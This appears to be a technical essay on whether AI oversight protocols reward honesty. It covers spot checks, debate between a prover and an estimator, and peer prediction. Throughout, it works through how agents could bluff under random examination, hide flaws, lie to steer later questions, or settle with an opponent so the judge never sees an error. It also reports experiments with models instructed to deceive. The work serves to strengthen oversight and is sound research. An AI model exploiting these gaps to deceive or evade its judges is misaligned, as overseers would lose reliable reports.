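One agent with both preferences is a pessimist that treats each probability p as w(p) = p/(2 − p), which lowers 80% to 67% but leaves 100% unchanged. When the possible rewards are 0, 3,000 and 4,000, it values a lottery at 3,000 × w(chance of at least 3,000) + 1,000 × w(chance of 4,000).

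| Situation | Value of the honest report | Value of the bluff |
|---|---|---|
| The judge always examines the report | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| 25% chance of examination; the agent multiplies the probabilities | 429 | 444 |
| 25% chance of examination; the agent values each stage separately | 429 | 381 |

The agent in the last row first values each report as if the judge will examine it, at 3,000 or 2,667, and then discounts both values by the same factor for the chance of examination. This agent satisfies independence across stages, so random checking doesn't change its answer. The agent in the middle row combines the stages before weighing anything, and random checking does change its answer.

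The payoffs in the other branches also matter. Suppose the agent that multiplies has to answer four such questions and the judge always examines exactly one. The agent earns 3,000 for certain if it reports honestly on all four. It values bluffing on one at 2,825 and bluffing on all four at 2,667, so it is honest throughout. The same agent bluffs when the judge examines nothing and pays nothing three quarters of the time.

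A developer who tested this model with every report examined would therefore be misled about how it behaves under spot checks. The bluff earns 3,200 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would have bluffed in the test too. The pessimist was honest only because the reward for honesty was guaranteed, and the spot checks removed that guarantee. A reward of 3,500 for an honest report would keep it honest in all three rows.

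The designer can't assume that violations always run in this direction. In *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, Jain and Nielsen (2024) tested lotteries across the full range of probabilities and found the opposite pattern much more common among their participants. Such people would take the gamble when the alternative was certain and become more cautious once random checks diluted both options.

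### The dispute over random selection

Economists argued over this premise in the 1980s because it affected how they interpreted a finding called preference reversal. Experimenters offered people a bet with a good chance of a modest prize, the P-bet, and one with a small chance of a large prize, the $-bet. Many people chose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. This pattern looks like a failure of transitivity, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, describe three arguments that the payment method might have produced it.

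The experimenters usually paid participants for one randomly drawn task. Charles Holt argued in 1986 that participants might therefore treat the whole experiment as one large lottery. If a participant multiplied the probabilities together and had preferences that violated independence, their answer to each task could depend on the other tasks, so someone who preferred the $-bet might choose the P-bet.

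Karni and Safra (1987), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, found the same difficulty in a single pricing question. In the standard method, a participant who owns a bet names the lowest price they would accept for it, and then receives a random offer. If the offer is at least the named price, the participant sells the bet, and otherwise they play it. By naming a price, the participant therefore answers a separate question for each possible offer, and the random offer determines which answer counts. Karni and Safra show that the method elicits what a bet is worth to someone if and only if that person's preferences are linear in the probabilities, which requires independence.

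The pessimist that multiplies probabilities can overstate its price. It values an 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,667, so it would sell that bet for 3,000 if that were the only question. Now suppose the device offers 3,000 with probability 25% and otherwise offers nothing. If the agent names a price low enough to accept the 3,000, it has a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 60% chance of 4,000, which it values at 2,646. If it names a price above 3,000, it always plays the bet, which it values at 2,667, so it names the higher price.

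Uzi Segal's 1988 argument keeps independence across stages and drops reduction. The participant sees two stages. The first settles whether the offer is below the named price, and the second is either the bet or a draw from all the offers above the price. The participant replaces each second-stage lottery with the sure amount that is worth as much to them, but may violate independence in working out those amounts. Segal gives a numerical example in which such a person prefers the P-bet but names a higher price for the $-bet. Independence across stages doesn't ensure an honest price here because the person groups many offers into one branch. It makes each answer honest only if the agent treats each possible check as its own branch.

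These arguments have not held up well as an explanation of preference reversal. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) conclude that violations of independence or reduction can't adequately explain it, and that the main cause is that people overprice long shots with large prizes. Loomes and colleagues report that Tversky and colleagues found similar reversals in people who answered hypothetically and people who had real incentives, so the payment method can't fully explain the reversals. But the logical point about random selection does not depend on explaining those experiments.

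*Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) shows that, assuming only monotonicity, paying for one randomly drawn question makes honesty optimal, and that it is essentially the only payment method that does. Monotonicity means that if the agent replaces what it gets in one branch with something it likes better, and leaves the other branches alone, it likes the whole package better. This is weaker than independence in the usual sense, because it doesn't require the agent to multiply probabilities or even to assign a probability to each branch. An agent like Holt's violates monotonicity because the contents of one branch affect how it ranks options in another.

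Paying for every answer requires a different condition, which Azrieli and colleagues call "no complementarities at the top". Roughly, the agent's favourite package must consist of its favourite answer to each question taken alone. The model that hedged about the bug violates this condition because the two answers were worth more to it together than separately.

Whether monotonicity holds can depend on how the questions are presented. *Separated Decisions* tested lists of choices in which participants were paid for one row. Showing the rows in random order on separate screens restored honest answering. Participants then contradicted themselves more often from row to row, which the paper attributes to their actual preferences. For an oversight protocol, this suggests asking the agent about each item separately instead of showing it the full list, although separate questions don't hide the chance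 that the judge will check nothing.

### Why reduction and independence across stages conflict

An agent that satisfies both reduction and independence across stages must satisfy the full independence axiom. Suppose it prefers lottery A to lottery B, and let C be any third lottery.

1. Compare a draw that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C with a draw that leads to B with probability p and otherwise to C. By independence across stages, the agent prefers the draw that can lead to A.
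2. By reduction, the agent values each draw exactly as it values the single-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.
3. The agent therefore prefers the single-stage mixture of A and C to the single-stage mixture of B and C, which is what full independence requires.

So an agent that violates independence, as the pessimist does, must violate reduction, independence across stages, or both. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, adds that these two conditions together with continuity imply expected utility, while either one alone is compatible with any preferences over single-stage lotteries. A designer who assumes only one of them therefore cannot infer how the agent will rank such lotteries.

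The version of the pessimist that multiplies probabilities is honest under the binarized scoring rule but bluffs when the judge examines reports at random. The version that values each stage separately doesn't bluff, but under the binarized rule it reports 0.78 when it believes 0.75. A protocol that uses both the binarized rule and random examination can't assume that either version both multiplies probabilities and values each stage separately. A general proof that assumed both would apply only to agents that satisfy independence, which the binarized rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

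This conflict is harmless if each question has one fixed prize and the score sets only the chance of winning it. Reduction and stochastic dominance are then enough for honesty, so the designer does not need to assume independence across stages. The conflict matters when an answer involves a trade-off between three or more levels of reward, as in the choice between a sure 3,000 and a gamble that pays 4,000 or nothing.

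The evidence from people favours independence across stages if the designer has to choose between the two assumptions. Segal reads the experiments as showing that people often violate reduction but seem to satisfy compound independence. That fits the difficulty people had in multiplying probabilities under the binarized rule, and gives a reason to expect random checks to work better on people than payment in chances. It is little help in predicting which condition a language model is more likely to satisfy.

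### When an answer changes the next question

Even a risk-neutral agent that satisfies every axiom may lie under random selection if its answers affect what the judge asks next. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, give an example with two bets. A forecaster believes outcome 1 has a 30% chance and outcome 2 a 70% chance. In the first bet, either outcome pays 1 if the forecaster chooses correctly. To learn more, the experimenter then changes the payments for the second bet to 3/4 for the outcome the forecaster chose first and 3/2 for the other. The experimenter pays out only one of the two bets, drawn at random.

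If the forecaster honestly bets on outcome 2 both times, the bets are worth 0.7 and 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525, for an average of 0.6125. If it bets on outcome 1 first, that bet is worth 0.3, but outcome 2 then pays 3/2, so a second bet on outcome 2 is worth 0.7 × 3/2 = 1.05. The average is 0.675, so the forecaster does better by lying.

A similar problem arises when an experimenter keeps raising a sure payment until the agent prefers it to a gamble, then pays for one of the questions at random. If the agent stops when the payment equals the gamble's value to it, it receives something worth that amount whichever question is paid. If it holds out a little longer, it has some chance of a larger payment. Echenique and Prasad show that the experimenter can often correct for this, because agents that value the gamble more also stop later, so each stopping point corresponds to one true value. They also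 describe a scheme that removes the incentive to hold out by basing payment only on the agent's last decision. This scheme needs few questions because it repeatedly halves the range of possible values.

Adaptive questioning is common in oversight. In Li and colleagues' debate, Alice's answer at one level determines what the human might see at the next, but this is harmless because an honest Alice wins on every branch. A protocol that gives a graded score for each sampled sub-claim would lack this protection and could reward Alice for an early answer that leads to easier questions.

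### Randomising in equilibrium

Independence also supports many equilibrium arguments. A checker who always inspects the same place is easy to evade, so the equilibrium of a checking game usually requires the players to randomise. Under independence, an agent that is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between taking either one and tossing a coin to decide, so it is willing to randomise.

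Suppose Alice hides an error in part 1 or part 2 of a proof, and Bob can inspect one part. He wins 4,000 points from her if he finds the error in part 1, 3,000 if he finds it in part 2, and nothing if he looks in the wrong part. If both rank rewards by their average, then in equilibrium each chooses part 1 with probability 3/7, and Bob wins about 1,714 points on average.

Now suppose Bob is the pessimist that multiplies probabilities. If Alice hides the error in part 1 about 45% of the time, inspecting either part is worth 1,149 points to him. Tossing a coin to decide which part to inspect is worth 1,126, which is 23 points less. Whatever odds Alice chooses, he does better by inspecting one part for certain than by randomising. But if he always inspects part 1, Alice hides the error in part 2, so he should inspect part 2, and so on. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even though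 it is zero-sum in points.

Crawford (1990) proves this in *Equilibrium without Independence* for any game of this shape with two different positive prizes, provided at least one player strictly dislikes randomising. An agent that likes randomising does not cause this problem, because it will mix willingly. The experiments Crawford reviews found both types in similar numbers. In one of them, 45% of observations violated independence, and of those violations, 59% fitted a liking for randomising and 41% a dislike of it.

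Crawford proposes a weaker concept called equilibrium in beliefs. Each player may be certain what it will do, while the other player is uncertain and assigns probability only to that player's best options. Such an equilibrium always exists in finite games if preferences are continuous. In the example, Bob inspects one part, and Alice, who doesn't know which, thinks there is a 3/7 chance that it is part 1. This is less reassuring for systems that train against each other over many rounds, because Alice could learn which part Bob tends to inspect. A designer can avoid the problem by having the protocol pick the part at random, so that Bob doesn't have to be willing to randomise.

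The players' interests are also not fully opposed, for much the same reason as in debates with graded scores. If Alice ranks rewards by their average, she expects to lose 1,714 points in the equilibrium in beliefs, while Bob values his position at 1,149. Both would rather have Alice give Bob 1,400 points for certain, with the proof left uninspected. If the rules allow them to agree on a score, the judge never learns of the error.

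Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, study players who satisfy independence across stages but do not multiply the stages' probabilities. Whether a Nash equilibrium must exist depends on the order in which a player imagines the random choices. If each player imagines its own draw coming first, an equilibrium always exists. Each option the player might draw is then worth the same sure amount to it, so it doesn't mind randomising.

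If a player imagines the opponent's draw coming first, her own randomisation changes the lottery she faces after each of the opponent's moves, and she may strongly prefer some mixtures to others. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, the opponent is willing to randomise only if the player uses her second option exactly half the time. The player's best replies use that option either never or at least three quarters of the time, so there is no equilibrium. Dekel and colleagues prove that the usual method of showing that an equilibrium exists works for every such game only if the player maximises expected utility. The theorem leaves open whether equilibria often exist anyway.

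### What a win-or-lose rule fixes

Most of these problems disappear if the only outcomes are a win and a loss, the agent prefers to win, and it multiplies probabilities correctly. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion then can't change which of the two has the higher chance of winning. If an honest report wins for certain and a bluff wins 80% of the time, a 25% chance of examination reduces these chances to 25% and 20%, and the pessimist still prefers honesty. If the questions are fixed, the agent can answer each one as if it were the only one.

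An equilibrium is also guaranteed to exist. Each player wants only to maximize its chance of winning, which is linear in the probabilities with which it chooses its own options, so von Neumann's original theorem for zero-sum games applies. For example, if Bob wins the debate by finding the error in either part, Alice hides it in each part half the time. His chance of winning is then 50% whether he inspects part 1, inspects part 2 or tosses a coin to choose. Because the game is zero-sum, no settlement could make both players better off.

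A win-or-lose rule does not help an agent that fails to multiply probabilities. The model that gave a 60% chance to the bug might imagine that the bug's existence is settled before the judge's draw. Honest answers then make it certain to win or certain to lose, depending on whether the bug exists, while split answers give it a 50% chance either way. If it is averse enough to variation in its chance of winning, it will split its answers, although this lowers its overall chance from 60% to 50%. The rule also preserves any incentive to give a false answer that leads to easier questions.

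Adding even a small third level of reward can bring back the equilibrium problem. Crawford notes that the inspection game has an equilibrium when the two prizes are equal, but not when they differ at all and a player dislikes randomising. If Bob wins 3,000 points for finding the error in part 2 and 3,001 for finding it in part 1, there is strictly no equilibrium. But the pessimist would lose only about 0.02 points by tossing a coin, so in practice the players could come very close to an equilibrium.

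## Prover-estimator debate, premise by premise

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. The protocol is for debates in which the debaters themselves don't know which of their claims are true, so they have to state probabilities and a plain win-or-lose rule no longer works. Its rewards are graded and build up over several rounds, so its guarantee depends on premises about preferences that a win-or-lose rule would not require.

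### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano describe the problem in *Debate update*, after running debates between people. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes and very hard to factor.

The question is whether the number has any prime factors besides itself. An honest debater runs a fast test that shows the number is composite without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof of the test has an error somewhere. If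 the judge follows either argument down to one small step, that step will almost certainly look fine.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring. They worried more about physics questions. For every one they studied, it seemed possible to build a false argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one. Their method is to keep assuming relevant sub-claims that would each be about 50% likely if the answer were wrong. After ten, someone defending a wrong answer has about five false claims to build on and doesn't know which they are. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

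The same project stopped using win-or-lose scoring for claims about probability. If the honest probability is 98% and a liar says 99.99%, the liar's figure looks better whenever the claim turns out true, so the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a proper scoring rule and had debaters maximise their expected score, which again assumes risk neutrality. Prover-estimator debate also relies on maximising expected score, so it makes the same assumption.

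### How the protocol runs

Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. Before they start, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, the number of levels, d, and a limit, ρ, on how sensitive a conclusion may be to errors in its sub-claims. In the July 2026 version, the debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers yes or no.
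2. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted source of randomness draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
4. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, and the trusted source draws "true" or "false" for each. Bob's later probabilities can depend on the earlier draws. The agreed rule combines the draws into a verdict on the current claim.
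5. Let v be 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and let p be Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice receives (v − p)/ρ^k if she said p was too low, the negative of that if she said it was too high, and nothing if she said it was about right. The number k counts down from d to 1, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.
6. Alice picks a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and Bob's overall probability for it carries over. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the last level.
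7. The human judge decides whether the last sub-claim is true, and Alice bets on the direction of Bob's error once more, with a stake of 1. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't tailor it to the dispute.

Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. He needs to give probabilities that are consistent from round to round and that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, but he never has to find a flaw.

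Suppose ρ = 4 and d = 3, and the question is whether a certain number is prime. The number is composite, and its smaller factor lies in one of 64 ranges, but the judge can search only one range. Alice answers "prime". She splits the 64 ranges into four groups of 16, then one of those groups into four groups of 4, then one of those into single ranges. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows she is lying, but he doesn't know where the factor is. He spreads his doubt evenly, and at each step Alice says his probability is too low.

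| Claim | Bob's probability | Alice's reward if "true" | Alice's reward if "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is prime (her answer) | 0 | 1/256 | 0 |
| The whole span has no factor | 0 | 1/64 | 0 |
| The chosen quarter has no factor | 3/4 | 1/64 | −3/64 |
| The chosen sixteenth has no factor | 15/16 | 1/64 | −15/64 |
| The chosen range has no factor (judge checks) | 63/64 | 1/64 | −63/64 |

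Every row averages zero. If Alice had answered "composite", she would have received 1/256 for certain, so honesty earns more on average. But when she lies, she wins all three of the later bets in about 69% of debates and then earns 3/64, twelve times the honest reward. Only an agent that gives the rare large losses their full weight would therefore avoid the lie.

### What the theorems state

Let V be Alice's total reward. The completeness theorem covers an honest Alice. If her argument meets two conditions, provability and stability, she has a strategy for which

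E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The average is over the random draws in the debate. If each condition fails on at most a share γ of questions, the bound holds on all but a share 2γ.

The soundness theorem covers every strategy Alice might use. For each one, Bob has a reply that gives

E[V] < P[Alice answers correctly]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where the average is over questions as well as random draws. Bob can make η as small as he likes by using more computation.

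Together these imply the corollary about equilibrium. Suppose Alice commits first, Bob responds, and each gets within α of the best payoff available to them, where α is below ε/ρ^(d+1). Then Alice answers correctly on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions.

Provability means that a single strategy within Alice's abilities correctly answers the original question and every sub-claim in the argument. The corollary allows fewer exceptions to provability than the completeness theorem does. On a question where provability fails, Alice might lose about a whole unit by playing the honest strategy, which is 256 times what honesty earns her elsewhere in the example. Exceptions must therefore be rarer than about ε/ρ^(d+1), or one question in 5,000 when ε is 0.05.

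Stability limits how much errors grow between levels. If Bob's overall probability for each sub-claim is within e of the truth, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρe. The fractional block sensitivity debate of Li and colleagues has the same limit. A conclusion that holds if any one of its sub-claims is true has ρ = 1, and an argument that needs all four of its steps has ρ = 4.

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability used in the earlier main theorem. The earlier definition required ρ to be below 1, meaning that errors shrink from sub-claims to conclusion. It also limited Bob's error on each sub-claim separately, for every possible result of the ones before it, which leaves out errors that affect all the sub-claims together. For example, if Bob wrongly gave a 1% chance to all the sub-claims failing together, his probability for each one would be off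 by one percentage point, and so would his probability for any conclusion that depends on them. The error doesn't shrink in this case, so ρ can't be below 1 once such errors count.

Elizabeth Barnes raised a related objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the original protocol. Under the earlier definition, an argument could not qualify if errors could accumulate in it, as in a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition admits such arguments but reduces the honest reward, which falls to 1/10,000 with three levels and ten necessary steps per level. Barnes also said that the protocol does not solve her original examples, in which an honest argument can be as long and fragile as a dishonest one. If Alice knows the right answer but has only a fragile argument for it, Bob can defeat her by doubting many of the steps.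 This makes the protocol less useful, but lying still brings no gain on average, because soundness does not require stability.

Soundness instead relies on Bob having more computing power than Alice. The proof gives him a circuit of size on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of sub-claims per level and n is the length of the question. Each step of the circuit may consult Alice's strategy. Bob starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever Alice could run a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains.

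Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, and for a fixed q it grows only polynomially. But with q = 4, d = 3 and η = 0.05/256, the formula gives about 4 trillion times n, before any constant factor. Each adjustment also requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure. The procedure serves to prove that a good enough Bob exists, and training would have to find him some other way. In reply to another comment, Irving added that Bob must know what Alice knows, for example because both are the same model. A stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

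The proofs add up rewards across rounds and then compare only the averages, which assumes something about the debaters' preferences that none of these conditions covers.

### Adding up rewards across rounds

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ so that anything Bob gains by lying in one round, he loses in the next. Let e₀ be the error in his first probability, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ his largest errors at the three levels below. Against an honest Alice, with ρ = 4 and d = 3, lying changes his average total by at most

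e₀/256 + (4e₁ − e₀)/64 + (4e₂ − e₁)/16 + (4e₃ − e₂)/4 − e₃ = −3e₀/256.

In each bracket, the first term is his gain from a wrong verdict, which stability limits, and the second is the penalty for his previous error. All the later errors cancel, so lying never helps him, and a lie at the start leaves him worse off.

This works only if Bob counts 1/4 gained in one round as equal to 1/4 lost in the next. Suppose he is honest until the third round, where the current claim is true and needs all four of its sub-claims. He then gives each sub-claim a 1/4 chance of being false and arranges his probabilities so that exactly one comes out false. The verdict is "false", and Alice, who backed the claim, loses 1/4. She picks any of the sub-claims, the judge confirms it, and she wins 1/4 back, because Bob gave it only 3/4. Both end where they started, regardless of luck. But if Bob values the final round's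 reward at 99% of its amount, he comes out ahead by 0.0025, almost two thirds of the 1/256 that Alice earns for a right answer. A designer could offset this much impatience by making the stakes grow by a factor of 4.05 instead of 4, which would lower the reward for a right answer to about 1/269.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding up rewards is a separate premise from the expected-utility axioms. For an agent's ranking of whole histories, and of lotteries over them, to match the expected sum of rewards, the agent must satisfy the usual four axioms and a fifth, called temporal indifference. Without discounting, the fifth axiom says that if two continuations are equally likely and an extra event must come before one of them, the agent doesn't care which one it precedes.

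For example, suppose one continuation gains 1/4, the other gains nothing, and the extra event loses 1/4. If the loss comes before the gain, the total is zero whichever continuation occurs. If it comes before the other continuation, the total is either 1/4 or −1/4. An agent that likes to be sure of breaking even prefers the first arrangement. It can satisfy all four expected-utility axioms, but it violates temporal indifference.

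*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) makes weaker assumptions. It considers agents that satisfy the four axioms and ignore the past when they compare possible futures. For such an agent, each event adds to utility and multiplies the value of everything after it. A prover might care 10% less about the rest of a debate after losing a round. In the example with Bob's late lie, she would lose 1/4 and then win back 1/4, which she would value at only 0.225. The shortfall of 0.025 is over six times the reward for a right answer.

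### Ranking debates by their average

The theorems bound the average of V but not how much it varies. In the example, Alice gains at most 1/256, or about 0.004, from the right answer, but she can gain close to 1 in the last round. Suppose Bob correctly gives the final sub-claim a 10% chance of being true. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.9 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 0.1. The gamble has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

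In a common approximation, a gamble's value is its mean plus λ/2 times its variance, where λ measures the agent's taste for variance. This gamble is then worth 0.045λ, which is more than 1/256 if λ is above about 0.09. That is a very slight taste for risk, since an agent with λ = 0.09 would value an even chance of 1 or nothing at 0.511 instead of 0.5.

This alone doesn't give Alice a reason to lie, because her answer affects only the initial reward. She can answer truthfully, collect the 1/256, and still take the gamble in the last round. A taste for variance changes her answer only if lying gives her a better gamble than she could get after telling the truth. This could happen if the rules, or her training, made her argue for the answer she gave. If that answer is right and her argument is provable, both debaters may know which sub-claims are true. Bob's probabilities would then be close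 to 0 or 1, leaving little to bet on. An obfuscated argument for a wrong answer leads to sub-claims that neither debater can settle, which gives Alice more to gamble on. A designer who forces Alice to defend her answer may therefore make the debate easier to follow but unintentionally reward her for lying if she is risk-loving.

Alice's choice also depends on what she counts as one outcome. If developers set her reward to the average over 100 independent debates, the variance of this gamble falls to 0.0009 while the average reward for right answers stays the same. She would then need a λ of about 8.7 to prefer the gambles.

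Bob's risk aversion does less damage here than under the quadratic scoring rule. Suppose he thinks the final sub-claim is true with probability t and reports p. If Alice bets in the right direction, he loses |t − p| on average, but the variance of his loss is t(1 − t) whatever he reports. So under the same approximation, his best report is t.

The designer could also turn the final total into a chance of winning one prize. In the example, totals range from −340/256 to 341/256, so a right answer would raise Alice's chance of winning by at most 1/681, or about 0.15 percentage points. As with the binarized scoring rule, the guarantee would then depend on reduction, which here would have to hold over a long chain of random draws and for a very small difference in the overall chance.

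### Averaging over questions

Because the soundness bound averages over questions, it can hold even if lying earns far more than honesty on a few of them. Suppose Bob has a blind spot that lets Alice earn 0.1 by lying on one question in 2,000. This adds only 0.00005 to her overall average, which is less than an η of 0.05/256, but on those questions a lie earns about 25 times as much as an honest answer. Alice gains little from lying if she chooses one policy for all questions by its average score, but she has a strong reason to lie if she recognises one of these questions and considers it on its own. The theorem would still hold if the rare question were whether a system is safe to release, but it would give a developer little assurance about the answer. Li and colleagues avoid this weakness because their guarantee applies to each question separately.

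The equilibrium corollary also requires players to respond to very small differences in reward. With ε = 0.05, the tolerance ε/ρ^(d+1) is 0.05/256, or about 0.0002, so the guarantee doesn't cover a debater who treats rewards within 0.001 of each other as equal. Even with players this precise, the corollary guarantees correct answers on only 75% of questions. Guaranteeing 95% requires ε = 0.01, which lowers the tolerance to about 0.00004.

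Random variation makes differences of this size hard to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates, 64 in this example, to get a useful signal. But if rewards have variance 0.09, an average over N debates has a standard error of 0.3/√N. A difference of 1/256 is then twice the standard error at about 24,000 debates, and a difference of 0.0002 at about 9.4 million.

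### Who commits first

Alice commits first because the soundness proof builds Bob's strategy as a reply to hers. An honest Alice can commit without knowing Bob's strategy, since hers does well against any Bob. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has nearly adapted to her current strategy.

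The order matters because the initial reward is for matching a draw from Bob's probability, which may be wrong. If the right answer is yes and Bob gives it probability p, Alice's expected initial reward is p/256 for answering yes and (1 − p)/256 for answering no. The two are equal when p is 1/2, and an estimator can get stuck near there. This happened in a sample debate from *When Debate Fails*, in which Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models on the protocol. If Bob is confidently wrong, a false answer earns Alice more, as long as he plays the later rounds the same way after either answer. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy for Alice. She has a reason to answer correctly only if Bob is already accurate or she expects him to become accurate in response to her strategy.

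In the dominant-strategy protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice needs no such expectation about Bob. Each run also has only one reward, so she does not have to add up rewards across rounds.

Part of the prover-estimator guarantee still holds even if Alice has none of the assumed preferences, because the soundness bound applies to every strategy she might use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can therefore judge whether training has worked from her average payoff. If she averages 0.0037 in the example and η is 0.0002, she must be answering at least 256 × 0.0035, or about 90%, of questions correctly. This requires developers to measure a very small average precisely. It also requires Bob to play about as well as the Bob in the proof, since Alice could reach the same average by lying against a weaker Bob.

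## Rewards for agreement and consistency without a known answer

A debate ends with a sub-claim that a human can judge, and a forecast can eventually be compared with an event or with a human's final belief. For some questions, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime or whether a proof too long for anyone to read has a gap, the judge has no such check and can only compare answers with each other. Peer prediction rewards an agent according to how its answers relate to other agents' answers, and consistency schemes according to how its own answers fit together.

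### Two reviewers and a program

Suppose Alice and Bob review the same programs separately, and each either spots a flaw or finds nothing wrong. Alice, Bob and the judge agree on how often each combination of findings occurs.

| | Bob spots a flaw | Bob finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice spots a flaw | 8% | 12% |
| Alice finds nothing | 12% | 68% |

If Alice spots a flaw, there is a 40% chance that Bob does too (8/20). If she finds nothing, the chance is 15% (12/80).

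The simplest scheme gives a point when the two reports match. It fails here to make honesty Alice's best strategy, even if Bob is honest. When Alice spots a flaw, reporting it matches Bob's report 40% of the time and reporting "clean" matches it 60% of the time, so she scores higher on average by hiding the flaw.

Peer prediction instead rewards Alice for helping an expert predict Bob's report. Without her report, the expert gives a 20% chance that Bob reports a flaw. A report of "flaw" from Alice raises this to 40%, and a report of "clean" lowers it to 15%. Her reward is the logarithm of the factor by which her report changed the expert's probability for what Bob actually reported.

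| Alice's report | Reward if Bob reports "flaw" | Reward if Bob reports "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| "Flaw" | ln(40/20) = 0.69 | ln(60/80) = −0.29 |
| "Clean" | ln(15/20) = −0.29 | ln(85/80) = 0.06 |

If Bob is honest and Alice has found a flaw, reporting it earns her 0.105 on average and hiding it earns −0.079. If she has found nothing, saying so earns her 0.008 and a false alarm earns −0.141. The same holds for Bob, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium.

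But there are others. If Bob reports "clean" for every program, Alice earns 0.06 by doing the same and loses 0.29 by reporting a flaw. If both always report "flaw", each earns 0.69 per program, about 25 times the average of 0.028 for honest reporting. The judge learns nothing about the programs from either strategy.

These high rewards depend on the expert continuing to treat the reports as honest. If the expert learns that Bob always reports "flaw", it will predict that report with certainty, so Alice's report can't improve the prediction and her reward is zero. Coordinating is still an equilibrium, because she can't get a higher reward by reporting anything else, but it now gives a lower reward than honesty.

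### What the 2026 theorems add

The guarantee Qiu and colleagues prove relies on an expert that adapts in this way. Their scheme adds up these log rewards over every other participant and every expert. The experts earn the logarithmic score of their predictions, so they also do best by being honest.

Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts start with the same joint probabilities for everyone's answers (a shared prior), as in the table of reviewers. If everyone else is honest, the average loss from lying is a relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and can't be negative. In the honest equilibrium, each participant's average reward is the mutual information between its answers and the others' answers. Altering an answer according to a rule can't add information about the others' answers, so no other equilibrium gives a higher average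 reward.

Both steps compare averages, so they assume risk neutrality. When Alice spots a flaw, she loses points 60% of the time if she reports it and 40% of the time if she hides it. If her developers will deploy her only when she scores above zero on this program, she should hide the flaw. So should an agent with exponential utility that is cautious enough to value a 50% chance of 1 point at less than about 0.23 points.

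The shared prior is also a strong assumption, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, since developers train models on different data. Theorem 2 replaces it with a large and diverse pool. Participants and experts draw their priors independently from the same population, and honesty is then an approximate equilibrium if there are at least

16(I + L)/ε × ln[(I + L)/ε + |A|/δ]

participants and as many experts. Here I limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L limits how much two agents' priors can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, ε is the most anyone can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If I and L are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, a question with four options needs about 1,500 of each. Free-form answers of up to 1,023 characters would need about 1.6 million. Smaller pools may also work, but the theorem does not cover them.

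### Experiments with peer prediction

In the main training experiment, the four participants were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the one expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using scores from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

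Small experts detected deception surprisingly well. A model that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert needs another model's answer. An expert that can solve the problem itself has little need of one, but a weak expert depends on it, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive answer does it more harm.

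The results varied with the models and the subject. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 80% of them, depending on which of six experts made the predictions. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

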